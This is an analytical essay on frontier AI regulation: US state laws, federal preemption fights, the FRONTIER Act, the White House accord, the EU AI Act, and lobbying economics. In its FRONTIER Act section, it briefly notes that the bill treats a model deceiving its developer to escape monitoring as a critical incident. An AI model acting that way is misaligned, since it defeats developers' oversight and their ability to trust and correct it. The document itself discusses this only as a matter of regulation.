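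The industry lost where governors were willing to resist. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI law in May 2026, but he signed it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). In June, senators and the White House discussed trading federal preemption of state AI laws for child-safety laws, but the talks have not produced a statute. The companies' most valuable request, a federal law that limits state regulation and imposes few requirements of its own, has failed every time Congress has considered it.

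### Export controls and a voluntary accord

The Trump administration's attitude shifted in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented ability to carry out cyberattacks. Officials who had dismissed talk of AI risk began to discuss balancing innovation and safety, and some considered a licensing system like the one for medicines. The president chose a weaker measure, signing an order in early June for voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a bipartisan bill released a few days later.

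On 12 June the administration acted much more drastically, restricting Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models using export controls, which Congress wrote to keep sensitive technology from foreign rivals. Bullock explains that Anthropic could no longer let foreign nationals use Fable 5, which in practice forced it to withdraw the model from the public altogether. He takes no side in the dispute over how serious the vulnerability behind the decision was, but he thinks the government was caught by surprise, stretched legal powers never meant for AI, and gave the company no due process. Anthropic has since publicly released a successor to Fable 5.

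The government had no AI safety statute, yet it took one of a rich company's leading products off the market within days. This episode doesn't fit a simple account of lax regulation. But nobody could have predicted the decision from a published rule, and no rule requires the government to do the same to the next dangerous model.

The administration wrote rules for reviewing frontier models but kept them private. Leading developers discussed them at a White House meeting in August (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*). Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the White House to publish the rules, partly because Congress could not sensibly turn them into law without seeing them.

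On 29 September Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, his preferred name for AI. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists the four layers of control it describes:

1. internal controls on what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release;
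2. an internal team that checks those controls;
3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
4. an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure somebody fixes the problems.

A frontier developer that did all this well would be doing more than SB 53 requires. But the accord sets no penalties, and it does not specify who picks the auditors or what standards they apply, as NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) notes. Trump called it "morally binding". The companies helped to write it. Mark Zuckerberg said the leaders drafted a list of principles, according to Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026) in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*. The companies already did some of what it asks or had promised to, according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*.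 The text allows that Congress might one day make the steps compulsory.

### The FRONTIER Act

The most serious attempt at a federal law was the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft published on 4 June 2026 by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had supported the moratorium, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. It would have required large developers to publish safety frameworks and hire licensed auditors every six months. In exchange, it would have barred states for three years from enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models.

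Two software trade associations, BSA and ITI, supported the draft. Hendrix (2026) reports in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* that Public Citizen, a consumer group, and the AFL-CIO, the largest federation of American unions, objected to preemption. In a letter, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states warned that technology companies would use the preemption clause to get state laws struck down in court. Bullock called the draft the best federal framework proposed so far, but thought it would do more harm than good as written. Courts might, in Bullock's view, read the clause to cover far more than the three state laws on frontier safety.

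The sponsors took the frontier rules out of the larger package, revised them, and introduced them on 23 July as H.R. 9925. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has three tiers of duties:

| Who | Added duties |
|---|---|
| Any developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report with each model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending in three years | Publish and follow a safety framework; pay for a yearly audit of whether it does |
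| Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending in three years | Keep a licensed, independent verifier, which judges at least every six months whether the precautions are good enough |

A company enters a tier only if it exceeds both the revenue and the spending thresholds, so a newcomer with few sales could spend $10 billion on a model as capable as anyone's and still avoid the verifier. The bill defines precautions as adequate if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This resembles the cost-benefit test economists use to judge regulation, and it is just as hard to apply to frontier AI.

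The bill is tougher than the June draft in some ways. The draft allowed 15 days for most incident reports. Unlike the draft, the bill counts a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring as a critical incident. The bill also lets the commerce secretary suspend the development, release or internal use of any frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order lasts at most 45 days. A final order lasts 90 days, and the secretary can renew it only after a new finding. Violations cost up to $10 million a day, and wilful violators could go to prison for ten years.

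The same section also protects the companies. It would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. A company could demand a hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order, and could later challenge a final order in court.

The bill is softer in other ways. It drops the draft's whistleblower section, which Bullock had considered weak but better than nothing. It exempts the verifiers' reports from freedom-of-information requests, though developers must publish redacted copies. It lets officials raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending but not lower them. If training methods improved so much that a model trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations became dangerous, Congress would have to amend the law to cover it.

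As introduced, the bill would stop states from imposing new duties on developers for catastrophic risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the laws of California, New York and Illinois as the bill's targets. This restriction is much narrower than the one in the June draft but, unlike that one, has no expiry date.

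Trahan changed her position after the Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. On 19 November she published an outline that makes the bill's requirements a minimum rather than a maximum, so that stricter state laws would survive. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that the new version would also require disclosures and audits when AI systems help to build their successors, and that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. Trahan has not released the full text. The House sent the original bill to two committees on the day it was introduced (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). The bill will lapse in January 2027 unless this Congress passes it first.

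### The European Union

The European Commission's 2021 draft of the EU's AI Act had no special rules for general-purpose models. It regulated AI according to its use, with the heaviest duties on "high-risk" uses such as hiring and policing. After ChatGPT appeared, the European Parliament added duties for the models themselves. In late 2023 France, Germany and Italy asked for self-regulation through codes of conduct instead. Two young developers, Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, had lobbied for lighter rules.

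The final act, passed in 2024, kept binding duties but made them lighter for most models. Every developer of a general-purpose model must write technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. The act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if it took more than 10²⁵ operations to train, a tenth of the American threshold. Developers of these models must also test them, reduce the risks, protect them against theft and report serious incidents. The duties began in August 2025. The Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026, with fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models already on sale when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply.

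A Code of Practice fills in the details, and companies may follow it to show that they comply. Independent experts led the drafting, with about a thousand participants. Two groups that monitor lobbying complained that the big developers got their own workshops. Some duties shrank between drafts. For example, the code at first listed large-scale discrimination among the risks that every developer of a systemic-risk model had to assess, but the final version of July 2025 does not.

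The code kept its core requirements despite industry pressure. Developers that sign it must bring in outside evaluators for models with systemic risk, unless the model is as safe as one already assessed or they cannot find anyone qualified. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety. Meta refused, saying that the code went further than the act. Meta must still obey the act but can show its compliance in another way.

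Dozens of European companies asked in July 2025 for a two-year pause in parts of the act. In November the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the EU's digital laws, which would postpone the rules for high-risk uses. It argued, correctly, that the technical standards companies needed were not ready. In May 2026 negotiators for the Parliament and the member states agreed on fixed dates. Duties for most high-risk uses moved from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products, such as machinery, moved from August 2027 to August 2028. The negotiators left the duties for general-purpose models in place. The delay is a substantial concession to companies that use AI in hiring or lending, but it makes little difference to how a frontier developer has to handle catastrophic risk.

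### What was proposed, requested and adopted

| Measure | Early version | What industry asked for | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047, then SB 53 | Shutdown ability, yearly audits, state agency | Anthropic: amendments. OpenAI, Google, Meta: no SB 1047 | SB 53 in force: published plans and incident reports, no audits |
| New York RAISE Act | Ban on unreasonably risky releases; fines up to $30 million | Rejection or lighter terms | Signed without the ban; fines up to $3 million; starts January 2027 |
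| Colorado AI Act | Duty of care against discrimination | Delay and repeal; xAI sued | Replaced by a law based on notices |
| Federal preemption | Ten-year moratorium on state laws | One national standard | No statute; Executive Order 14365 funds no rules of its own and threatens state ones |
| White House accord | Principles drafted with the companies | Voluntary commitments | Signed; no penalties |
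| FRONTIER Act | Audits, with a three-year freeze on state laws | A ceiling on state laws | Not passed; Trahan now proposes a floor |
| EU rules for general-purpose models | Binding duties, added by Parliament | Self-regulation | Binding, with fines since August 2026 |
| EU Digital Omnibus | Delay of high-risk duties | Two-year pause | High-risk duties delayed; general-purpose duties kept |

Most changes between the first and last columns loosened the rules, which fits what Moss and Carpenter call corrosive capture. But by their standard, a change in the industry's favour is some evidence of capture, not proof. The companies' requests are well documented for SB 1047 and RAISE. It is much harder to show that the final laws are worse for the public than the bills they replaced, because that depends on how dangerous the models are. The pattern also weakens after April 2026, when Illinois added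 audits, the FRONTIER Act became stricter on incidents than the draft before it, and Trahan dropped the ceiling on state laws.

### Are these rules lax?

The first benchmark is what most people say they want. In a 2026 Annenberg Public Policy Center survey cited by Hendrix, 65 per cent of Americans said the government had done too little to regulate AI. American rules are lax by this standard, though it is unclear from this answer which rules people have in mind. A parent worried about chatbots and an engineer worried about cyberweapons could both have answered this way.

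Companies in some other dangerous industries need government approval for their products. A drug company must show the Food and Drug Administration that a medicine is safe and effective before selling it. A nuclear reactor needs a licence, and an airliner needs a certificate. Boeing's own employees did most of the checks on the 737 MAX, but they were supposed to check it against the government's requirements. By contrast, a frontier AI developer in the United States writes its own safety framework, decides whether a model meets it, and then releases the model.

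Carmakers are perhaps a fairer comparison, because they too can sell new models in the United States without prior approval. They certify their own cars, but the federal government writes the safety standards and can order a recall of defective cars. No American law sets comparable technical standards for frontier developers. The FRONTIER Act would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks and create something like a power of recall.

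The fines are also small compared with OpenAI's revenue, which NDTV Profit put at close to $70 billion a year. At that rate, California's maximum penalty for one violation equals about eight minutes of revenue. A fine of 3 per cent under the EU's act would be around $2 billion. The FRONTIER Act's ordinary penalty of $1 million a day would total about half a per cent of annual revenue if a violation lasted all year, so a company might rationally pay it. The prison sentences for defying an emergency order would be harder to treat as a business expense.

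The last benchmark is the access that AI evaluators say they need. Stephen Casper and colleagues' *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) argues that auditors who can only query a model will miss problems, and that they should also be able to examine its internal workings and how the developer built and tested it. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act entitles outsiders to this access. The accord promises an auditor but doesn't specify what the auditor may see. Illinois's law at least requires audits. The EU's code comes closer to what evaluators want, for companies that follow it. The FRONTIER Act would come closer still, since its verifiers could see unredacted records, interview staff and inspect systems.

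The binding American rules are lax by all three benchmarks. The EU's rules for frontier models are much stricter, though they do not require a licence either.

### The case for restraint

Rules that fall short of every benchmark can still be the right ones for now. Medicine regulators can demand proof of safety from clinical trials, but no equivalent test exists for general-purpose models, so an official who had to license one would be approving or blocking it on weak evidence. A licence might also reassure the public more than it should, which was one of Newsom's complaints about SB 1047. Bullock, who wants much stronger federal law, still considers SB 53's light touch a good thing. The treatment of Fable 5 is also a reason to be careful about giving officials broad powers over models before there is agreement on when to use them.

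This is a good argument against licensing in 2024 or 2025 but a poor one against audits and incident reports, because uncertainty about the danger is a reason to collect information about it. Six of the companies promised outside audits in September 2026, so they could probably have met the audit requirement that California removed from SB 53 a year earlier, especially since it would not have started until 2030.

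The innovation argument against regulation is that rules delay useful products and are hardest on small firms. Matt Schruers, head of the trade association CCIA, says inconsistent state rules could drive some services out of certain states (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. Its economist estimated that federal preemption of state rules would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. Some $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, a figure based on the association's own assumptions.

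The patchwork of state laws may be a real burden for most businesses that use AI, but for frontier developers it has so far amounted to three laws, which fall mainly on companies with more than $500 million in revenue. Bullock describes the laws' transparency rules as substantially identical, and a company that can spend billions on training can afford to send three similar reports. Schruers's argument also supports a strict national rule as much as a weak one, so it doesn't justify overriding state laws before Congress has written a replacement.

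Another concern is competition with China. MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws* reports that Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who co-sponsored the FRONTIER Act, warned that fifty different state laws could make the United States fall behind. If the most capable models confer a military advantage and China would not slow down in return, a long delay to American models could make the world more dangerous even if it made each model safer. Licensing might well cause such a delay, but publishing a framework or reporting a break-in within 72 hours would not. Few of the rules that legislators weakened or removed would have held up a release for long. The main exceptions are SB 1047's precautions before training and the original RAISE Act's release ban, which would have applied only to models that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or a billion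 dollars in damage.

Trump has said the United States is "leading by a lot". If he is right, the country can accept some delay. A thin lead would make competition a stronger argument against delay, but it would also strengthen the case for protecting models against theft. SB 53 requires companies to describe how they protect their models, while the EU's act requires them to have protections in place.

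## Does it matter that the developers are so few?

Five of the six companies that signed the White House accord train frontier models. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, by the research group Epoch AI (2026), estimates how much computing power each of them was using at the end of 2025. The unit is the computing power of one H100, a widely used Nvidia AI chip.

| Developer | H100 equivalents | Likely range | Main source of computing |
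|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Rents from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Its parent, Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Rents from Google and Amazon |
| Meta | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Its own data centres |
| xAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | Its parent, SpaceX |

OpenAI and Anthropic have grown faster than almost any company of their size. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts their combined annualized revenue at $30 billion at the start of 2026 and $105 billion by August. In the third quarter, OpenAI's revenue was about $10 billion and Anthropic's about $17 billion, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*. The gap is smaller than it looks, because Anthropic counts the full price of some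 sales made through cloud companies, while OpenAI counts only its own share (Financial Express, *Anthropic vs OpenAI*). Anthropic went public in November and was worth nearly $1.8 trillion after its first day of trading, according to Mint's *Anthropic shares soar 21% in blockbuster debut*.

Neither company owns much of the hardware it uses. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Some of these suppliers also own part of their customers. Amazon holds 14.6 per cent of Anthropic and Google 13.4 per cent, though their shares carry no votes (Lichtenberg, *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO*, 2026). Among chip makers, Nvidia agreed to invest $10 billion in Anthropic alongside the public sale, and AMD, Broadcom, Micron and TSMC took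 smaller amounts (Observer, *Dario Amodei Takes Anthropic to Wall Street in Record $81 Billion IPO*, 2026).

Venture capital firms, by contrast, spread their money over many young companies, most of which build products on other people's models or train smaller ones. A venture firm may own part of OpenAI and still want models to be cheap and newcomers to be free of paperwork.

### Why newcomers seldom reach the frontier

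Training a model costs about the same whether a thousand people use it or a billion. If training cost $10 billion, a company with a billion users, roughly as many as OpenAI has, would have to recover $10 per user, and a rival with 10 million users would have to recover $1,000. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, concluded that the market for the most capable models tends towards natural monopoly, meaning that one firm can serve it more cheaply than several. Data, chips and skilled researchers are also scarce, and one company can adapt the same model to many uses for less than separate companies would spend.

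Entry has since become far more expensive. Anthropic has committed about $895 billion to computing and infrastructure, with some $70 billion due within a year, according to News' *Anthropic shares rise over 30% in market debut* (2026). Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent more than $210 billion on capital investment in the third quarter of 2026, according to Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026).

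However, no developer has a monopoly so far. Five developers still compete at the frontier, and OpenAI fell behind Anthropic by some measures in 2026 before recovering with new models and large price cuts. In *Concentrating intelligence*, Korinek and Vipra (2025) describe competition among the leaders as fierce and say the market may become more concentrated later. The frontier is also only part of the industry. Epoch AI thinks the five developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025.

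### How small numbers help an industry to lobby

In the example of five firms facing a $10 billion safety rule, lowering the rule's chance of passing by one percentage point was worth $100 million to the firms together. Suppose a campaign that does this costs $50 million. If the firms are equal in size, each gains $20 million from it, so none will pay for it alone, although as a group they would double their money. Now suppose one firm would bear 60 per cent of the rule's cost. It gains $60 million from the campaign, so it pays the full $50 million and is $10 million better off. The other four gain $40 million between them and contribute nothing.

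Five equal firms can also split the cost at $10 million each. Each would prefer the other four to pay, but if one drops out, the others notice and can retaliate. Millions of voters cannot keep track of each other this way.

Judging by computing power, no frontier developer has 60 per cent of the industry's stake. OpenAI has about 28 per cent of the five developers' computing power, so in the example it would gain $28 million and would not pay for the campaign alone. But the real stakes may be far larger than $10 billion. A rule that cut Anthropic's market value by 1 per cent would cost its shareholders about $18 billion, so reducing the rule's chance of adoption by one percentage point would be worth $180 million to them. A company of that size can profit from a $50 million campaign even if its rivals contribute nothing.

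A merger should have much the same effect as unequal size. If three of the five equal firms merged, the new company would have 60 per cent of the stake and would pay for the campaign. In *Political Power and Market Power*, Cowgill, Prat and Valletti (2024) tested whether companies lobby more after they merge, using American data from 1999 to 2017. After the average merger, the companies involved spent $70,000 to $180,000 more on lobbying each half-year, an increase of about 15 to 35 per cent. The increase was larger when the companies were big or belonged to the same industry. Trade associations in the industry also spent more. Mergers made companies more likely to open their first in-house lobbying office, and once a company had one, it lobbied in 87 per cent of the remaining half-years.

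Companies choose when to merge, so an ambitious manager might cause both the merger and the lobbying. Cowgill and colleagues tried to deal with this by using economy-wide waves of mergers that affected some companies more than others, and got a similar result. They found little sign that companies had raised their lobbying beforehand to get the merger approved. Campaign contributions rose only slightly, and in some versions of the analysis the increase could have been chance.

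Other research is more mixed. Cowgill and colleagues summarise work by Matilde Bombardini, who found in 2008 that industries with a larger share of big firms lobby more. Bombardini and Francesco Trebbi found in 2012 that firms in concentrated industries tend to lobby on their own, while firms in competitive ones more often work through trade associations. But Nolan McCarty and Sepehr Shahshahani compared whole industries in 2023 and did not find a strong relationship between economic concentration and the concentration of lobbying spending. A merger is a sudden change within one industry, so studying mergers may reveal an effect that other differences between industries obscure.

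Mergers therefore probably increase lobbying, but the typical increase would be negligible for a frontier developer. Baumgartner also found that resources only weakly predict who wins.

### Are a few firms easier to regulate?

Having few developers helps the government too. An agency with 100 specialists could assign 20 to each of five developers, but only one to each of a hundred. Vipra and Korinek add that a developer with few competitors may feel less pressure to release models early and neglect safety research. Neither advantage is guaranteed. Boeing is the only American maker of large airliners, and the FAA still failed to understand the software on the 737 MAX.

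It is less clear whether competition helps a regulator learn the truth. Callander and Li (2024) argue in *Regulating an Innovative Industry* that it can leave the regulator knowing less, even though competitors could expose one another.

In the model, a regulator decides whether to approve a new technology. One firm, the incumbent, already sells an older product, while the others, the entrants, earn nothing yet. Every firm has its own version of the new technology, and if the regulator approves it, the best version takes the whole market. The firms know how good each version is and whether it would do harm. The regulator knows only the odds and can learn more only from the firms' recommendations.

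1. If the incumbent is the only firm, it recommends approval only when the new product is better than its old one. The regulator wants the same thing, so it can safely follow the advice.
2. Entrants earn nothing unless the regulator approves. An entrant with the winning version recommends approval even if that version is harmful, so its recommendation tells the regulator nothing about safety.
3. The incumbent never recommends a harmful product, because it would rather keep selling the old one. But it also opposes a good product if an entrant would win the market with it.
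4. A regulator that forbids new products unless somebody convinces it otherwise can therefore trust only the incumbent. The incumbent recommends approval only if its own version is the best of all and better than the old product, and every additional entrant makes that less likely.

If each of *n* firms has an even chance of developing something better than the old product, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − ½ⁿ. The chance that the incumbent has the best version and recommends it is that figure divided by *n*.

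| Number of firms | Chance that a better product exists | Chance that the regulator approves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 75% | 38% |
| 5 | 97% | 19% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 10% |

Competition here leads the regulator to approve fewer products, and its mistake is to keep good ones off the market. Callander and Li give the example of FM radio in the 1930s, when RCA, the leading company in AM radio, told the regulator that FM signals would interfere with AM and with early television. The regulator restricted FM heavily, which delayed its spread by more than a decade. In the model, this kind of mistake happens even when the regulator is honest and doing its best for the public, though an observer might take it for regulatory capture. Such a regulator might even prefer to grant the incumbent a monopoly, because the incumbent would then give it truthful advice.

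The result changes if there are so many firms that the regulator expects the best version of the product to be good. The regulator then approves by default, and forbids the product only if no entrant speaks up for it. It approves a harmful product whenever an entrant would win with it, so with *n* firms it stops one only one time in *n*. The more the regulator fears harm, the more firms it takes for it to approve by default.

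American law already allows frontier models by default, for reasons unrelated to the number of developers. If the second version of the model applies, five developers are better than fifty, because officials would learn of a harmful product one time in five instead of one time in fifty.

Even that may be too hopeful, because Callander and Li's model assumes that a firm's profit rises with the quality of its product and that only low-quality products cause harm. A harmful product therefore earns little, and the incumbent does not want to sell it. But a frontier AI system that writes excellent software and also helps criminals break into banks might be very profitable, which would give even a monopolist a reason to mislead the regulator. Callander and Li also leave out hard evidence, such as test results that officials can check, which would make the firms' advice less important.

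### Four ingredients of political power

In *Regulating AI*, Callander (2025) argues that an industry's political influence depends on four things: how many votes it can deliver, how sympathetic its message is, how much money it has, and whether its voters live where the electoral system makes their votes count. Wealth alone therefore does not guarantee political power. He expects AI companies to gain in all four respects as they grow, which is why he describes regulation as a race against the industry.

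Frontier developers have the money to lobby. Mortgage lenders spent about half a billion dollars on lobbying before the 2008 crisis, which is less than three days of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

Developers can deliver fewer votes than their size suggests. They employ few people for companies worth more than a trillion dollars. OpenAI has around a billion users, but they live all over the world, and someone who uses a chatbot to plan meals probably won't choose a senator on that basis. Business customers may be more useful allies. By September 2026, according to Mint, more than 11,900 customers had each brought Anthropic at least $100,000 over the previous year. Many of them have employees and lobbyists of their own.

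The developers' message is unusual for an industry. When Anthropic's shares began trading, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that AI could compress a century of scientific and medical progress into a decade, and in the same statement warned that people might lose control of AI systems. The prospect of cures is popular, but the warning supports the case for regulation. Most Americans already say that the government has done too little about AI, so the developers cannot count on much sympathy.

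Geography also limits the developers' political influence. Most frontier developers have their main offices around San Francisco, so they have few employees in most congressional districts. Their suppliers are spread much more widely. Amazon, which is also Anthropic's largest outside shareholder, has warehouses and data centres across the country, so a legislator who has never met anyone from Anthropic may have thousands of constituents who work for Amazon. This helps the developers only when their suppliers want the same thing from government.

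### Do the splits cancel the advantage?

AI developers, Nvidia and venture investors often want different things from regulation. Developers compete for the same customers, and they took different sides on SB 1047. Nvidia sells to all of them, so it has little reason to care about a rule that moves business from one developer to another, but a limit on training would reduce its sales. Venture investors worry about rules that burden startups that don't yet have compliance departments.

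Callander hopes that an industry divided in this way would be too weak to overwhelm the government, and that rivals would reveal what they know as they lobby against each other. The second hope seems to conflict with his model with Li, in which adding rivals makes lobbying less informative. The two may still be compatible. An entrant in that model gains nothing by exposing a harmful product, because it has nothing else to sell, whereas a frontier developer with a successful AI model on the market might gain a great deal by exposing a fault in a rival's. But the developer would hesitate if its own AI model might share the fault, or if the scandal might lead to rules for everyone.

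Shared ownership also weakens the rivalry. For every dollar of value that Anthropic loses, Google loses about 13 cents through its shares. A rule that hurt Anthropic and helped Google's own Gemini models would therefore be worth less to Google than to a company with no stake in Anthropic. A rule that hurt both developers would cost Google twice, once directly and once as a shareholder. These holdings therefore make lobbying together against common costs more attractive to the companies, relative to lobbying against one another.

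There is some evidence that owners influence a company's politics. Companies make campaign contributions through political action committees (PACs). A 2020 study by Marianne Bertrand and colleagues, which Cowgill and colleagues summarise, found that after an investor bought a large stake in a company, the company's PAC became twice as likely to donate to a politician whom the investor's PAC supported. The effect may be weaker for Anthropic, because its co-founders keep control and Google and Amazon cannot vote their shares.

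But Google and Amazon also supply Anthropic's computing and sell its models. Lichtenberg reports that Anthropic has promised to spend at least $121 billion with Google and $110 billion with Amazon over the next several years, and that it made about 44 per cent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 through cloud companies' marketplaces. Anthropic says in its prospectus that Amazon, Google and Microsoft are at once its investors, customers, distributors and competitors, and that it cannot fully anticipate the conflicts this creates. Anthropic would take a risk by campaigning hard for a rule that its suppliers hated. These figures don't show that it has ever held back for that reason, and its support for SB 53 suggests that it still has some freedom.

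The splits therefore matter most for bills that treat companies differently. If one of the five equal firms expected to gain from a rule, it would have a reason to spend against the other four, and a legislator could cite its support as proof that the industry can tolerate the rule. The splits matter much less when a measure would raise or lower every developer's costs. Five competing developers and Nvidia all signed the White House accord.

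Companies can also lobby together on a bill that appears to divide their interests. Investors in start-ups lobbied against the RAISE Act alongside the technology trade groups, even though it was aimed at the largest developers. The investors may have feared that a later law would cover smaller companies, or hoped that one of their start-ups would grow large enough for the act to apply.

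## Do developers want weak rules or rules that keep rivals out?

Critics of the large AI companies agree that the companies have too much influence over regulation, but disagree about what the companies want from it. Some say the companies exaggerate the dangers of AI so that governments will pass rules that only rich firms can afford to follow. Others say the companies warn of danger in public and then lobby against any rule that would bind them. This disagreement affects policy because critics who fear barriers to entry usually want fewer rules, while those who fear weak rules want stricter ones.

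### Bootleggers and Baptists

In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle used Sunday bans on alcohol sales to explain a common kind of political coalition. Baptists supported the bans on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, gained customers when legal shops closed. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for a law that also enriched the bootleggers, and the two groups didn't have to meet.

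The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, applies this story to AI, with safety advocates as the Baptists and large developers as the bootleggers. It accepts that many advocates are sincere and that some people in the industry share their fears. But compliance costs tend to burden small firms most, so established firms gain regardless of intent. R Street also suggests that competitive pressure may lead companies to seek protection from the state. Adjusted for quality, the price of generative AI models has fallen by about 80 per cent since 2023, and some ten companies are close behind the five or six leaders. Existing companies can lobby for such protection, but the founders of companies that do not exist yet cannot lobby.

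Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, made the same argument in a June 2023 essay. His bootleggers were chief executives who hoped regulation would protect a cartel of approved AI suppliers from start-ups and open-source competitors. That October, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of attempting regulatory capture.

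LeCun was especially worried about open models. Their developers publish the weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so that anyone can run and alter the model. Ball (2025) acknowledges in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that these developers often cannot monitor users, and cannot stop them from removing safeguards. A law that required developers to do either would exclude open developers of any size. This is a better argument than the one about compliance costs, because exempting small firms would not solve the problem.

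Wei and colleagues list Andreessen Horowitz and LeCun among those whose accusations of capture seem to serve their own interests. Andreessen Horowitz invests in start-ups, and Meta, where LeCun worked, was then giving its models away. Their interest is a reason to check the accusation against what the accused companies have done, though it doesn't make the accusation false.

### Safety in public, lobbying in private

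The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, makes the opposite accusation. It says companies spent 2023 insisting that they favoured regulation, then abandoned that position when the political mood changed. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate committee that regulation was "essential", and fifteen months later his company was lobbying against SB 1047. AI Now also criticises Anthropic, which it says was slow to give the bill even qualified support.

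AI Now also thinks that concern about catastrophe brought governments closer to the companies. Officials worried about these risks worked with developers on voluntary tests and paid less attention to the harm AI was already doing. R Street and AI Now both think fear of catastrophe has helped the companies, but R Street expects it to produce a barrier to entry, while AI Now expects voluntary promises.

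Most of the experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed shared AI Now's worry about weak rules. Some mentioned attempts to weaken the EU's AI Act by raising its computing thresholds or widening its exemption for open models. Only three brought up competition, and two doubted it was a motive. One said developers had not yet made a commercial success of their products, so they were not trying to protect one. The other said regulatory barriers were irrelevant when a training run costs a billion dollars. The first reason no longer holds, since OpenAI and Anthropic now earn tens of billions of dollars a year. The second reason has become stronger as training has become more expensive.

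A former congressional staffer described a motive that fits both accusations, that developers want weak rules and that they want to keep rivals out. A large company may ask the government to require what the company already does, because it would then pay almost nothing extra to comply while its competitors would have to catch up.

### What the companies have asked for

Ball observes that technology companies have rarely lobbied for barriers against competitors in recent decades, though they have been good at exploiting existing laws. Altman is the main exception among frontier developers, since he proposed in Senate testimony that a federal agency license the most capable models. But he did not ask for rules on small firms, and in a 2023 statement quoted by The Decoder, he and two colleagues warned against applying similar standards "to technology far below this bar".

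OpenAI later stopped calling for licensing. In March 2025, when the White House invited comments on AI policy, the company asked for relief from state laws in return for voluntary cooperation with the federal government. The table summarises what the main companies have requested in filings and public statements.

| Company | Main requests | Likely effect on smaller American rivals |
|---|---|---|
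| OpenAI | Licences for the most capable models (2023); relief from state laws and limits on Chinese models (2025) | Licences could burden challengers; relief from state laws would help them |
| Google | One federal framework; liability for misuse to rest mainly with those who deploy a model | Mostly helpful |
| Meta | Freedom to release open models; no SB 1047 | Helpful, especially to those who build on its models |
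| Anthropic | Binding transparency and audits; tighter controls on chip exports | None below the thresholds; a burden for challengers near the frontier |
| Nvidia | Fewer limits on chip exports | Small |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Rules on harmful uses, not on building models; federal law in place of state laws on development | Helpful |

A duty to pay for copyrighted training data would be an excellent barrier to entry, because OpenAI or Google could afford licences that a start-up could not. Yet in comments to the US Copyright Office in 2023, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic all argued that training on copyrighted work was fair use, which needs no licence. Andreessen Horowitz took the same side. The developers evidently preferred free data, even if start-ups got it too. Three of the largest developers also opposed SB 1047, which would have covered only very expensive models.

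Anthropic is the most plausible bootlegger, since it has asked for binding rules more often than its competitors. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, accused it in October 2025 of using fear to capture regulators. Anthropic published a fuller programme on 30 November 2026. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, by its chief executive (Amodei 2026), proposes five elements for federal law: risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that builds its successors, and a controlled pace of progress at the frontier.

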